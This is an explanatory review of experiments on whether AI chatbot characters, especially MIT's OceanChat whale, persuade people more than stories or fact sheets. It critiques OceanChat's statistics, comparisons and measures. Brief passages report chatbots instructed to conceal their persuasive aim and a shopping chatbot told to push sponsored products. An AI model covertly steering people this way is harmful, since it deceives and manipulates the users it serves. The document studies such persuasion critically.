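# Do conversational AI characters persuade people more than static text? Evidence from story-based behaviour-change experiments

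## What is being compared: stories, characters, conversation and text

A conversational character is a chatbot that speaks as a persona, such as a patient or an animal, and replies to what the user writes. Large language models, the systems behind services like ChatGPT, have made these characters cheap to build, and researchers have begun to test whether the characters can persuade people to change what they believe or do. This research draws on two older fields, the psychology of narrative persuasion and human–computer interaction (the study of how people respond to machines). A typical experiment compares the character with static text, a fixed message that the reader cannot answer or steer.

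The experiment in *OceanChat* (Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes, 2025) had roughly the following design. One group read a page of facts about where plastic in the sea comes from and what it does to marine life. Another group read about the same problem in a first-person story told by a beluga whale. A third group saw the whale on a screen and exchanged typed messages with it, and the whale asked them to give up single-use bottles.

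Suppose the people who talked with the whale end up keener to avoid plastic than the people who read a list of facts. The first group had a story, a speaker with a name and a face, replies to what they wrote, tailoring of those replies to their circumstances, more time on the subject and, in many such systems, a voice and a moving figure. Any of these could have produced the difference, and some may have reduced it. To isolate the effect of one feature, an experimenter needs two groups that differ only in that feature.

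| Ingredient | Pair of conditions that isolates it | What tends to change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Story form | The same facts as a list and as a story, both static, with no one addressing the reader | The story runs longer or leaves facts out |
| Speaking character | The same story from a neutral narrator and from the whale; or a whale chatbot and a plain chatbot with the same arguments | Pictures, animation, emotional tone |
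| Conversation | The whale's full material on one page, and the same material released in reply to the user | New arguments in the replies, more time |
| Personal tailoring | Replies that use what this person wrote, and equally long replies that do not | The untailored replies seem evasive |
| Time and amount of information | A longer and a shorter version in the same format | Fatigue, dropout |
| Voice and animation | The same words from a moving, speaking figure and in print | A slower pace |

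The page of facts and the silent whale differ in at least two rows of this table, and the silent whale and the talking one differ in at least three. An experiment with only these three groups can show that a combination of features works, but not which of those features caused the effect.

What the comparison group received matters just as much. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of attempts to correct misinformation, describes the evidence on corrective stories as inconclusive, partly because studies with positive results often compared a story with no correction at all. Such a study can show that a corrective story works better than no correction, but not that it works better than a plain correction.

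### Stories

Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, adopt a definition of narrative with three elements: characters, who may be animals or objects with human traits; events that unfold over time; and causes that link one event to the next. Every story has a character by this definition, but the whale differs in that it addresses the reader directly.

The leading explanation of why stories persuade is transportation, or being absorbed in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a blend of mental imagery, feeling and focused attention, and built a questionnaire to measure it. Readers rate statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. In the first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer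 to those of the story. The questionnaire is designed for finished texts, so it doesn't suit interactive stories well. *The As-If Machine* (2026), whose participants wrote stories with an AI, had to change "reading" to "writing" for those participants and drop two items about named characters.

Absorption in a story is supposed to work by reducing counter-arguing, the silent rebuttal people make while reading something they disagree with. Devasia, Zhao and Lee (2025), in *Does the Story Matter?*, trace the strongest version of this idea to the communication researchers Slater and Rouner, who held that readers cannot be transported, or absorbed, and counter-argue at the same time. But Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled nine experiments and found that stories provoked less resistance than other messages by about 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect.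 Across 25 studies, the correlation between engagement with a story and resistance to it was −0.13, so engagement accounts for less than 2% of the variation in resistance. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* also reports that an identical narrative produced different patterns of transportation and counter-arguing in each of three separate samples.

This absorption can also make a story less persuasive. Readers who have stopped rebutting arguments may also have stopped weighing them, including the good ones. Green and Appel cite experiments by Krause and Rucker which suggest that stories help when the facts are weak and that plain presentation may do better when they are strong. If the case against single-use plastic is strong, a moving story about a whale could distract readers from it. Clustering the arguments may reduce this problem. In *Fact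 versus Fiction*, Krause-Galoni and Rucker found that readers thought more about arguments clustered together in a story than about scattered ones, and remained absorbed.

### Characters

The usual case for giving a chatbot a persona rests on a theory from the 1990s known as "computers are social actors". Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues proposed that people automatically treat machines as they treat other people, without believing that the machines are human. In the theory's best-known test, a computer tutored students and praised its own teaching. Students who then rated the computer on that same machine did so more favourably than those who used an identical one in the next room, as if they were being polite to it.

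Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this experiment with 132 participants. The original had about ten students in each group and average ratings of 5.6 and 4.5 out of 10, whereas Heyselaar found an average of 5.7 in both groups. One possible explanation is that people treat a machine socially while its behaviour is new to them and stop once they are used to it. The replication used a bare desktop program that never called itself "I", so it does not show how people treat a talking whale. It is still evidence against the claim that people automatically and permanently treat machines socially, and a reason to expect that the appeal of AI characters might fade.

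Two points complicate the chatbot experiments. First, Reeves and Nass distinguished the automatic reaction they described from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a thing has human traits. A questionnaire about how human-like the whale seemed therefore measures something other than what the theory describes. Second, conversation is itself a social cue. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care*, which applies the theory to chatbots, ranks interactive language among the most powerful cues, alongside names, avatars and voices. Even a chatbot with no persona is to some degree a character, so no experiment can completely separate character from conversation.

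Distrust can counter the pull of a friendly character. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, people can resist a message by contesting its content, its source or its tactics. Knowing that the source is an AI seems to matter little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read policy messages with an AI label, a human label or no label, and the labels made no significant difference to how far attitudes moved. Revealing the tactics had a larger effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label, and by only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the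 one to conceal its persuasive aim. That last group also reported more counter-arguing.

Green and Appel report that stories met less resistance than other messages even when their persuasive purpose was obvious. A whale character that openly pleads for the ocean may therefore not lose persuasiveness as the exposed chatbot did. The chatbot may have become less persuasive largely because people learned that something had been concealed from them, which would not happen with the whale.

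### Conversation and personal tailoring

The main argument for interactivity is that a conversation can address the reader's own objection, such as that refills cost too much or that one household makes no difference, while a page of facts covers only the objections its writer expected. This argument conflates exchanging messages with tailoring the content to the reader.

*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) compared a chatbot with a list of rebuttals to common objections to genetically modified food. Some participants saw all the rebuttals in the list, while others used the chatbot to choose the objections that concerned them. Both groups became much more favourable to genetically modified food than a control group, and the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot did better than the list. The chatbot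 gave only prepared answers, so the result is evidence against a benefit from interactivity itself but does not test tailored replies.

What the chatbot said also mattered far more than the chat format in a shopping study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). About 22% of participants chose a sponsored product from a search page that put sponsored items first, and 27% did so when a chatbot only displayed them first, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61% chose a sponsored product.

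Tailoring also covers several techniques. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes signals that the message is meant for the reader, feedback on the reader's own behaviour, and content that addresses what is holding them back. For example, a whale character could use the reader's name, comment on how many bottles they buy, or respond to their worry about cost. The same paper describes the evidence on personalisation as conflicting. Personalisation made no difference in one study of 77,000 people, but in another, a personalised GPT-4 persuaded people better than human opponents did.

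The whale also delivers fewer claims per minute than a page of facts, because it spends part of every reply on sympathy, scenery and questions. This could make it less persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counted the checkable factual claims in 91,000 conversations and found that the strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes much of AI's advantage over human persuaders to its higher density of claims. These are associations, and a model that cites more facts may differ in other ways too. The whale can make up the shortfall only if people stay with it longer, or if each claim is more persuasive because it answers an objection they actually have.

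### Reading the numbers

An invented example illustrates most of the statistics in these studies. Two hundred people rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they are to buy refillable products next month. A computer then randomly assigns 100 of them to a page of facts and 100 to a talking whale, and afterwards they all answer the question again. Because the assignment is random, any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance, including differences in traits that nobody measured.

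The facts group goes from an average of 50 to 54, and the whale group from 52 to 60. A study with no facts group would credit the whale with 8 points, although some of that rise also occurs without it. The gap between the final scores is 6 points, but the whale group started 2 points ahead. Researchers therefore adjust for the baseline, the answer given before the message:

post score = constant + treatment effect + slope × pre score + error

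The treatment effect applies only to the whale group. The slope measures how strongly earlier answers predict later ones, and the error is the part of each person's answer that the equation doesn't explain. With a slope of 0.8, the 2-point head start accounts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, which leaves a treatment effect of 4.4 points.

To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If the SD is 20 points, the effect is 4.4 ÷ 20 = 0.22 SD, which many papers write as d = 0.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 7.7 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The p-value is about 0.01, which means that if the whale and the page worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large in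 about one in a hundred experiments. The p-value is not the probability that the whale works no better than the page. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

In the same example, another 100 people read the silent whale's story, with an effect of 2.4 points over the facts and an interval from −0.9 to 5.7. Only the talking whale does significantly better than the facts, but this does not show that conversation made the difference. The direct comparison between the two whales gives a difference of 2.0 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 5.3, so the data do not show that either whale is better or that the two are equal. To support a claim of practical equality, researchers must fix a margin in advance and rule out any larger difference, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did when they excluded any effect of the AI label beyond 3.7 points in either direction.

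A mediator is something the message changes that in turn changes the outcome. If people come to like the whale and this makes them want to help, their liking is a mediator. A moderator is a characteristic of the person or setting that makes the effect larger or smaller, such as how much someone cared about the sea beforehand. The same variable can be either, as in *Empowering Stories*, where transportation moderated a story's effect in one experiment and mediated it in another.

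Mediators are hard to establish because researchers can randomly assign people to meet the whale but not to like it. People who like the whale may already have been more willing to give up plastic. If an analyst adds a likeability rating taken after the message to the equation above, the treatment effect no longer includes any effect of the whale's likeability, and the comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. Adding baseline scores doesn't cause these problems because the message cannot have changed them.

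### Four kinds of outcome

"Persuasion" can refer to four measurements. An attitude is a judgement, such as whether shops should have to offer refills. A stated intention is what people say they will do, like the rating in the invented example. Self-reported behaviour is what they say they have done, such as how many plastic bottles they bought last week. Observed behaviour is what somebody or something other than the participant records, such as a purchase on a till receipt, a vaccination in a clinic's register, or a donation leaving an account.

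People often fail to carry out their intentions, so a gain on one of these measures does not guarantee a gain on the next. Meeting a whale character cannot change what someone bought the day before, so if they describe those purchases differently within the hour, only their reporting has changed. A survey that shows pictures of products with prices and asks which ones the participant would buy resembles shopping, but it still measures stated intention because participants don't pay for or receive the products.

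## Stories against facts on the page, and stories told by an animated character

Researchers began comparing stories with factual messages, mostly to improve health campaigns, long before conversational AI characters existed. Their results provide a baseline for these characters. If a printed story is already much more persuasive than a page of facts, conversation may explain little of the success of a character that tells a story. The best summaries of this work are meta-analyses, which pool many experiments into one average and give more weight to the more precise ones.

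### The average advantage of a story

Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants that compared stories with messages without a story. The correlation between receiving a story and being persuaded was 0.063, or a difference of about 0.12 SD. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, looked only for experiments that questioned people both immediately after a single message and again later. They found 14, in which stories were more persuasive by 0.14 SD at the first measurement, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.24.

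Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, gathered 77 comparisons from experiments on film, television and radio. In 63 of them, the comparison group received nothing or an unrelated message, and stories shifted outcomes by an average of 0.24 SD. Only 14 compared a story with a non-story message with equivalent content. The average effect in those was 0.23 SD, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.60. The two averages are more likely to be similar because of chance and differences between the two sets of studies than because factual messages persuade hardly anyone.

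*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reported larger effects, but it too compared stories with control conditions rather than with equivalent factual messages. The table converts the correlations to SDs so that all the results are on one scale.

| Meta-analysis | Comparator | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Non-story message | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
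| Oschatz and Marker, at once | Non-story message | 0.17 | 0.16 | No data |
| Oschatz and Marker, later | Non-story message | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Equivalent non-story message | 0.44 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Nothing or unrelated message | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Braddock and Dillard | Control condition | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

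The measured effect of stories depends heavily on what they are compared with. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, found across 30 systematic reviews that stories did better than most kinds of control, but the evidence was mixed when the alternative was statistics. In a 1997 meta-analysis cited by Shen and colleagues, statistics did better than stories by a correlation of 0.101, or about 0.2 SD.

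Whether stories or statistics persuade more may also depend on the outcome measured. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis, statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. The meta-analysis closest to the subject of plastic is Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*. It found that stories about the environment raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on conditions such as whether the message had a local angle.

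The results in the behaviour column look encouraging, but they rest on few studies. Oschatz and Marker had four, with 932 people. Shen and colleagues had seven comparisons, and they suspect that the result is partly due to the video or tailored stories that most of those studies used. In *(Un-)scientifically spun*, Banerjee and Momsen (2025) gave 2,346 Americans different narratives about carbon dioxide emissions, then measured how much effort they put into a task that benefits the environment. An unscientific style changed beliefs more than a scientific one, but they found no significant effect of either style or content on behaviour. Because they compared kinds of narrative, their experiment doesn't show whether a story works better than a list of facts.

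Shen and colleagues found a significant correlation of 0.086 for audio and video stories and a non-significant one of 0.048 for printed stories. The difference between the two was not significant, so this is weak evidence that print is worse. Length may matter more, since printed stories under 400 words had almost no advantage (0.007), while longer ones had a correlation of 0.071. Stories encouraged screening and prevention but had no measurable effect on quitting smoking or drinking. That may be relevant to giving up bottled drinks, which also means breaking a habit, though it is different from giving up nicotine.

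### Whether the advantage lasts

In Oschatz and Marker's studies, stories were still 0.16 SD ahead at the later measurements, taken between one day and six months after the message. This figure is the difference between two groups, so it can hold steady while both drift back towards their old views. Oschatz and Marker favour that interpretation. Rahmani and colleagues report that effects declined over time in almost every study that measured them in both the short and long term.

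The gap may also shrink over time. Oschatz and Marker estimated that the advantage was 0.002 SD smaller for each additional day since the message, a slope they describe as close to zero. Over two months, however, that adds up to about 0.12 SD, or most of the advantage. This is only weak evidence of fading, because the estimate compares different studies with different delays.

Transportation, or absorption in the story, explained little of the advantage. It accounted for about 0.01 of the immediate effect, while everything else accounted for 0.13, and Oschatz and Marker could not detect an effect through transportation at the later measurement. They had few studies, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it gives little reason to assume that an absorbing story is persuasive.

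### A story that lowered support

Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, set out to write a story that would not persuade. Doctors, for example, often have to inform patients without steering them, and the researchers wanted to know whether storytelling was safe for this purpose. They preregistered a prediction of no difference.

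The 1,309 British participants read about BenoZenad, a fictional drug for a fictional illness, and its results in trials against another drug. Of these, 617 read bullet points in the style of a European regulator's summary, and 692 read a first-person account by a writer who looks into the drug for a friend with the illness. Both texts gave the same facts at about the same length and reading level, and the researchers kept strongly emotional language out of the story. Participants then imagined sitting on the committee that decides whether to license the drug, and rated their approval from 0 to 100.

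The bullet points produced more support than the story, with means of 63.13 and 58.41 (d = 0.18, p < 0.001). Story readers nevertheless rated their text as slightly more engaging (d = 0.12) and more immersive (d = 0.26), and they remembered a little more, scoring 5.80 out of 10 on a quiz against 5.55. When they could consult the text, the two groups scored about the same. They did not differ significantly in how much they thought the text was trying to persuade them. They rated the drug's benefits almost identically, but story readers rated its risks at 63.68 out of 100, compared with 58.79 among list readers.

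Freeman and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is an unintended difference in wording. Both texts said that 2% of patients on BenoZenad went blind, compared with 0.5% on the other drug, but the list called this a significant difference in risk while the story named blindness as a serious side effect. One participant who had read the list wasn't sure whether the drug made people go blind. The other explanation is that the story's narrator and sick friend made the danger feel more real, and participants did rate the story's language as more emotional.

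One result fits poorly with the wording explanation. When asked in a quiz which drug caused more blindness, 34.4% of story readers answered that nobody had reported any, compared with 27.5% of list readers. If the list had obscured the side effect, its readers should have made this mistake more often. The experiment can't show whether the wording explanation is right, because the format and the sentence changed together.

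Either way, the 0.18 SD difference is larger than the average advantage of stories in the meta-analyses by Shen and colleagues and by Oschatz and Marker, so a few phrases could create or cancel a typical story effect. An experiment that compares one story with one fact sheet mostly provides evidence about those two texts. Researchers need several of each before they can say much about stories in general.

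### Other ways a story can lose

A story can also persuade less than facts alone when the facts are strong, as Krause and Rucker found in *Strategic Storytelling*. Among participants who saw only the facts, 34% agreed to give their email address, compared with 18% of those who saw the same facts inside a story.

The effect of each format also depends on how ready the audience is to act. *Narratives or not?* describes an experiment with 593 people on persuading parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. Factual messages raised intentions more than stories did among those who were not ready to act, while both formats worked among those already considering or preparing for vaccination. This fits poorly with the theory that stories overcome resistance, since stories should then help most with unready parents.

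Itani, Saini and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes outweighed statistics when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or something that affects the reader personally. Plastic in the ocean is a remote problem for many people, so a whale's story might have to create that engagement itself.

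### Stories told by an animated agent

All of these experiments compared one fixed message with another. Manuvinakurike, Velicer and Bickmore (2014) took an early step towards AI characters in *Automated Indexing of Internet Stories for Health Behavior Change*. They collected 260 first-person accounts of successful weight loss from websites, averaging 327 words each. Participants either read two of these stories as text or heard an animated agent tell them in a synthetic voice with matching gestures. Independently of the format, the stories were either picked at random or chosen for that person by an algorithm.

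The algorithm gave most weight to how ready the person was to change, and also tried to match the author's age, sex, race and education to the person's. The researchers used an online marketplace for small paid tasks to recruit 107 Americans who were willing to lose weight. Four dropped out, all from the groups with the agent, leaving 103. Before and after the stories, participants rated their confidence that they could lose weight (self-efficacy) and the pros and cons of doing so. They also rated how much they enjoyed each story and identified with its author.

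| Average result | Agent, matched (35 people) | Agent, random (19) | Text, matched (26) | Text, random (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence | 5.54 | 0.68 | 3.54 | 0.87 |
| Enjoyment | 2.15 | 2.45 | 3.15 | 2.89 |
| Identification with the story | 1.58 | 1.55 | 2.89 | 2.32 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.13 | 2.82 | 1.31 | 1.87 |

Matched stories raised confidence significantly more than random ones (p = 0.02). Confidence did not differ significantly between people who read the stories and people who heard them from the agent (p = 0.84). Neither matching the stories nor changing how they were delivered affected how people weighed the pros and cons. Participants found the agent's stories easier to understand, but they enjoyed and identified with the text more. These differences were large.

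The benefit of matching may not come from tailoring alone. The algorithm also preferred stories with a positive tone and used clarity of writing to break ties, so the matched groups may have received better stories. The null result for the agent is also imprecise. With about 50 people on each side of the comparison, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.4 SD in either direction, so the pilot could easily have missed an effect as large as the average advantage of stories. The published statistics for confidence also imply more participants than the 103 who finished, so the exact p-values warrant some caution.

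The lower identification is less surprising given that a computer-generated figure recited a real stranger's memories of diets and children in the first person. A whale that tells its own story avoids that mismatch, and current synthetic voices are far more natural than those of 2014. The pilot also predates large language models, and its agent told the story without holding an open conversation, so the pilot tests the effect of a face and a voice but not of replies to what the user says.

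### What to expect from an AI character

OceanChat's static whale story is fictional and printed, and neither feature is a reason to expect a large effect. In Oschatz and Marker's data, fictional stories had an advantage of only 0.07 SD immediately after the message, and the interval included zero. A reasonable guess is that a story like the whale's has an advantage of around 0.1 SD over a good page of facts, though a small disadvantage would not be surprising.

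An advantage of 0.14 SD is hard to detect. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, roughly as in the BenoZenad experiment, that advantage comes to 3.5 points. An experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 or 200 per group, an experiment would most likely find no statistically significant difference between the story and the facts, even if the story were slightly better.

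The story form alone would not explain a large effect. If a talking character's effect were 0.5 SD larger than that of a page of facts, the story form could plausibly account for about a quarter of the difference, and the rest would have to come from the conversation, personal tailoring, extra information or extra time. If the character's effect were 0.3 SD compared with a group that read nothing, there might be nothing left to explain, because ordinary films and radio dramas have about the same effect.

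## OceanChat: talking with a whale, a jellyfish or a seahorse about plastic

OceanChat tests that expectation by comparing a page of facts, a static story and a talking character in one experiment. Pataranutaporn and colleagues built it in the Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab. They thought environmental education often raises awareness without changing behaviour, and hoped that talking with an affected animal would do more.

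### Three formats and three animals

The researchers recruited 900 people and gave each one of nine versions of a message about plastic in the ocean. The versions combined three formats with three animals: a beluga whale, a jellyfish and a seahorse. About 300 people received each format, and about 100 received each version.

The first format was scientific information in text and pictures. The second was a static story in which a 3D-rendered animal described its life in the first person. In the third, the animal moved on the screen, spoke aloud and held a short conversation. It told its story first, and the participant then had three turns to type a message and receive a reply in character. The animal also asked reflective questions and closed with a call to action. The replies came from gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap language model released by OpenAI in 2024 and far weaker than current ones.

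OceanChat used three animals, so its results depend less on the wording of a single text than those of the BenoZenad study. A phrase about whales that happened to be persuasive could not produce a gain across all three characters. But the three conversations followed the same script, so a strength or weakness in that script would affect them all.

The conversation added a voice, movement, tailored replies and questions to the static story. The questions alone could have had an effect, since people who type out their reasons for using less plastic may persuade themselves, whatever the animal replies. An experimenter could test this by giving another group the static story followed by the same questions and a box for their answers, but no replies.

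### Results on nine outcomes

The researchers measured nine outcomes. The scales for climate belief, policy support and sharing came from a 63-country project in which Vlasceanu, Doell and many collaborators compared ways of encouraging climate action. The table compares the conversation with the page of facts. A positive coefficient means the conversation group scored higher, after adjustment for other variables.

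| Outcome | Scale | Conversation minus facts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions to act sustainably | Questionnaire score | 0.173 | below 0.001 |
| Product choice | Preference for sustainable products in a hypothetical choice | 0.342 | 0.031 |
| Climate belief | 0 to 100 | 1.286 | 0.050 |
| Green consumption | Questionnaire score for how far environmental concern guides purchases | 0.077 | 0.079 |
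| Self-reported behaviour | Participants' account of what they already do | No detectable effect | |
| Policy support | 0 to 100 | No detectable effect | |
| Psychological distance | How remote climate change feels | No detectable effect | |
| Sharing climate information (two outcomes) | Willingness to share | No detectable effect | |

The gain in climate belief is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 2.6 points out of 100. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people, and the most successful one raised belief by 2.3%. OceanChat's estimate is a little over half of that, but it is a gain over a page of facts, which is a harder comparison than a group with no climate message.

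*The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes the 63-country project's fourth main outcome, an online task that measured how much effort people would put into helping the environment. None of the project's 11 interventions increased that effort, and several reduced it, even though some shifted beliefs, policy support or sharing. OceanChat had no such task. All nine of its outcomes are answers to survey questions, so the experiment cannot show whether its conversations would have done better on a task that requires effort.

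The experiment could easily have missed small effects on the other outcomes. With about 250 people per format in the analysis, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 SD, or about 0.18 SD if earlier answers explained half of the variation in later ones. It would most likely have missed a true advantage of 0.1 SD in policy support.

### How many of the gains hold up

The project page of Pataranutaporn and colleagues lists gains over "static approaches" in behavioural intentions, sustainable choices and climate belief. If the conversation had no effect on any of the nine outcomes and the outcomes were unrelated, the probability of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

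The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 9, or about 0.0056, and only intentions pass it. A more lenient method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It would require a p-value of at most about 0.011 for the second-smallest result, so product choice, at 0.031, also fails. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a later experiment from the same lab, did apply this correction.

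The weaker results, the gains in product choice and belief, are suggestive, but another experiment would have to confirm them. If the conversation had no effect on the eight outcomes other than intentions, and these were unrelated, the probability that two or more would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance would be about 6%. But the outcomes are related, because someone who feels more committed to the environment after the conversation, or who is in an agreeable mood, is likely to answer several of the questions more favourably. Chance results therefore tend to occur together, which makes the true probability higher than 6%.

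### The conversation against the static story

Another problem with the claim that the conversation beat "static approaches" is that Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the conversation and the static story with the facts, but not with each other. The story did not differ significantly from the facts in its effect on intentions (coefficient 0.039) or product choice (0.115). As in the invented example of the two whales, these comparisons do not show that interactivity made the difference.

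The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a starker case in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Suppose two identical experiments produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The two estimates are then only about 1.1 standard errors apart, which is well within what chance produces. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment.)

The published numbers allow a rough version of the missing comparison. Subtracting one coefficient from the other gives the gap between the conversation and the story, because the facts group cancels out:

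(conversation − facts) − (story − facts) = conversation − story

The gap also needs a standard error. If each format has n people, and answers vary by s after adjustment, then the standard error of the difference between any two formats is

standard error = s × √(2 ÷ n)

This is the same for all three pairs, so the standard error of a published comparison can also be used for the missing one. For product choice, the coefficient of 0.342 has a p-value of 0.031, which puts it 2.16 standard errors from zero. One standard error is therefore 0.342 ÷ 2.16, or about 0.16. For intentions, the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.04.

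| | Intentions | Product choice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation minus facts | 0.173 | 0.342 |
| Static story minus facts | 0.039 | 0.115 |
| Conversation minus static story | 0.134 | 0.227 |
| Approximate standard error | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the conversation–story gap | 0.06 to 0.21 | −0.08 to 0.54 |
| Approximate p-value for that gap | 0.001 | 0.15 |

For product choice, the data are compatible with anything from no advantage for the conversation to a sizeable one. For intentions, the conversation did better than both the static story and the facts. That result does not depend much on the exact standard error. The coefficient of 0.173 has a p-value below 0.001, so it is at least 3.29 standard errors from zero, and the standard error is at most 0.053. Even at that limit, the gap of 0.134 would have a p-value of about 0.01.

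These figures are approximate because they assume that the groups were similar in size and that answers varied to a similar degree in each. Exact values would require the original data. The figures do support a narrower version of the headline claim, that something in the conversation raised stated intentions above the level the story reached. The story accounts for about a quarter of the conversation's advantage over the facts (0.039 ÷ 0.173), which fits the small effects of stories in earlier research. The rest could come from anything the conversation added.

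### Problems with the measures

The result that survives these tests depends on the measure that is described least consistently. Pataranutaporn and colleagues present it as a measure of intentions, but at one point they describe it as plastic use over the past week. If the questions were about the past, the gain would reflect only a change in how participants reported their plastic use.

A mistake in the write-up is the more likely explanation. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, one of whom also led OceanChat, describe its result as an increase in "prospective" intentions. OceanChat also measured self-reported behaviour separately and found no change. If the intention questions had also been about the past, the two results should have been similar. This second argument is weakened by the published figures for self-reported behaviour, which imply standard errors that differ about tenfold between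 comparisons that should be almost equally precise. At least one of the printed numbers is therefore probably wrong.

The size of the effects is also uncertain. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, which normally means they are in standard deviations (SDs). With about 250 people per format, a coefficient in SDs would have a standard error of at most about 0.09. The standard error for climate belief is about 0.66, so the gain of 1.286 must be in points on the 100-point scale. The standard error for product choice, 0.16, is also too large for a coefficient in SDs. The paper does not make the unit clear, but if the coefficient is a number of products, the conversation led to roughly one additional sustainable choice for every three people.

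Whatever the units are, the p-values and group sizes imply that the advantage over the facts is at most about 0.2 SD for product choice and 0.4 SD for intentions. If the coefficient for intentions is in SDs, the effect is 0.17 SD, which is modest but somewhat larger than the usual advantage of a story over a factual message.

### Problems with the analysis

Two choices in the analysis weaken the protection that random assignment gives. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn against both in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showing that researchers can distort the results of a sound experiment by adjusting for something the treatment may have changed, or by removing participants on the basis of it.

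OceanChat's regressions adjust for how participants rated the character after the message, so in effect they compare people in different formats who gave the character the same rating. This removes any effect that works through liking the character. If the conversation makes the whale easier to like, a reader of the static story who rates it 6 out of 7 is probably fonder of animals to begin with than a chat user who gives the same rating, and may be readier to give up plastic for that reason. The adjustment would then also make the conversation look less effective than it was. Other hidden differences could push the estimate upwards, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

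The analysis also leaves out between 13% and 24% of the 900 participants, with 683 to 782 people included depending on the outcome. This can bias the comparison if different kinds of people are missing from each format. A conversation takes more effort than reading a page, and those who care least about the ocean may be the first to give up or answer carelessly. For example, if a group's average intention is 50 out of 100 and the fifth who drop out average 40, the average among those who stay is 52.5, although nobody has changed their mind. Adjusting for earlier answers removes most of this error, but not the part caused by differences those answers don't capture.

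### A follow-up without the animals

A month after OceanChat, the same three researchers released *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), an experiment with nearly identical measures but plain chatbots instead of sea creatures. Some participants talked with a chatbot that personalised its messages, some talked with a standard chatbot, and some read static statements. The messages followed one of four strategies, which included appealing to people's moral values, appealing to their future selves, and letting the language model choose the approach.

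The analysis covered 1,129 people, more than OceanChat's did, and their answers barely changed. The researchers also ran the experiment on language models answering as if they were people, and these simulated participants changed their answers far more. The published version, *From Synthetic to Human* (2025), takes its title from this gap. The gap is a reason not to use simulated participants to predict how well a persuasive chatbot will work.

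The human results matter more for OceanChat. They make it less likely that exchanging a few messages with a language model is enough to raise intentions, and more plausible that the story, the animal, the voice or the animation contributed. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question, including in their arguments and static texts. Gelman's point about comparing a clear result with a weak one also applies here.

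### What participants told the animals

The transcripts help explain why intentions might rise while little else changes. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that participants expressed heartfelt connections to marine life, but also described sustainable products as costly and hard to get. Some doubted that one person's choices make any difference.

A chatbot can answer only some of these objections. If someone thinks their own choices make no difference, it can explain how demand from many customers leads shops to offer refills. If they wrongly believe that a reusable bottle costs more, it can point out that the bottle may pay for itself within weeks. But it cannot help when refills really are more expensive or no shop in town sells them. Someone in that position may intend to use less plastic after talking with the whale and still buy the same bottles the following week.

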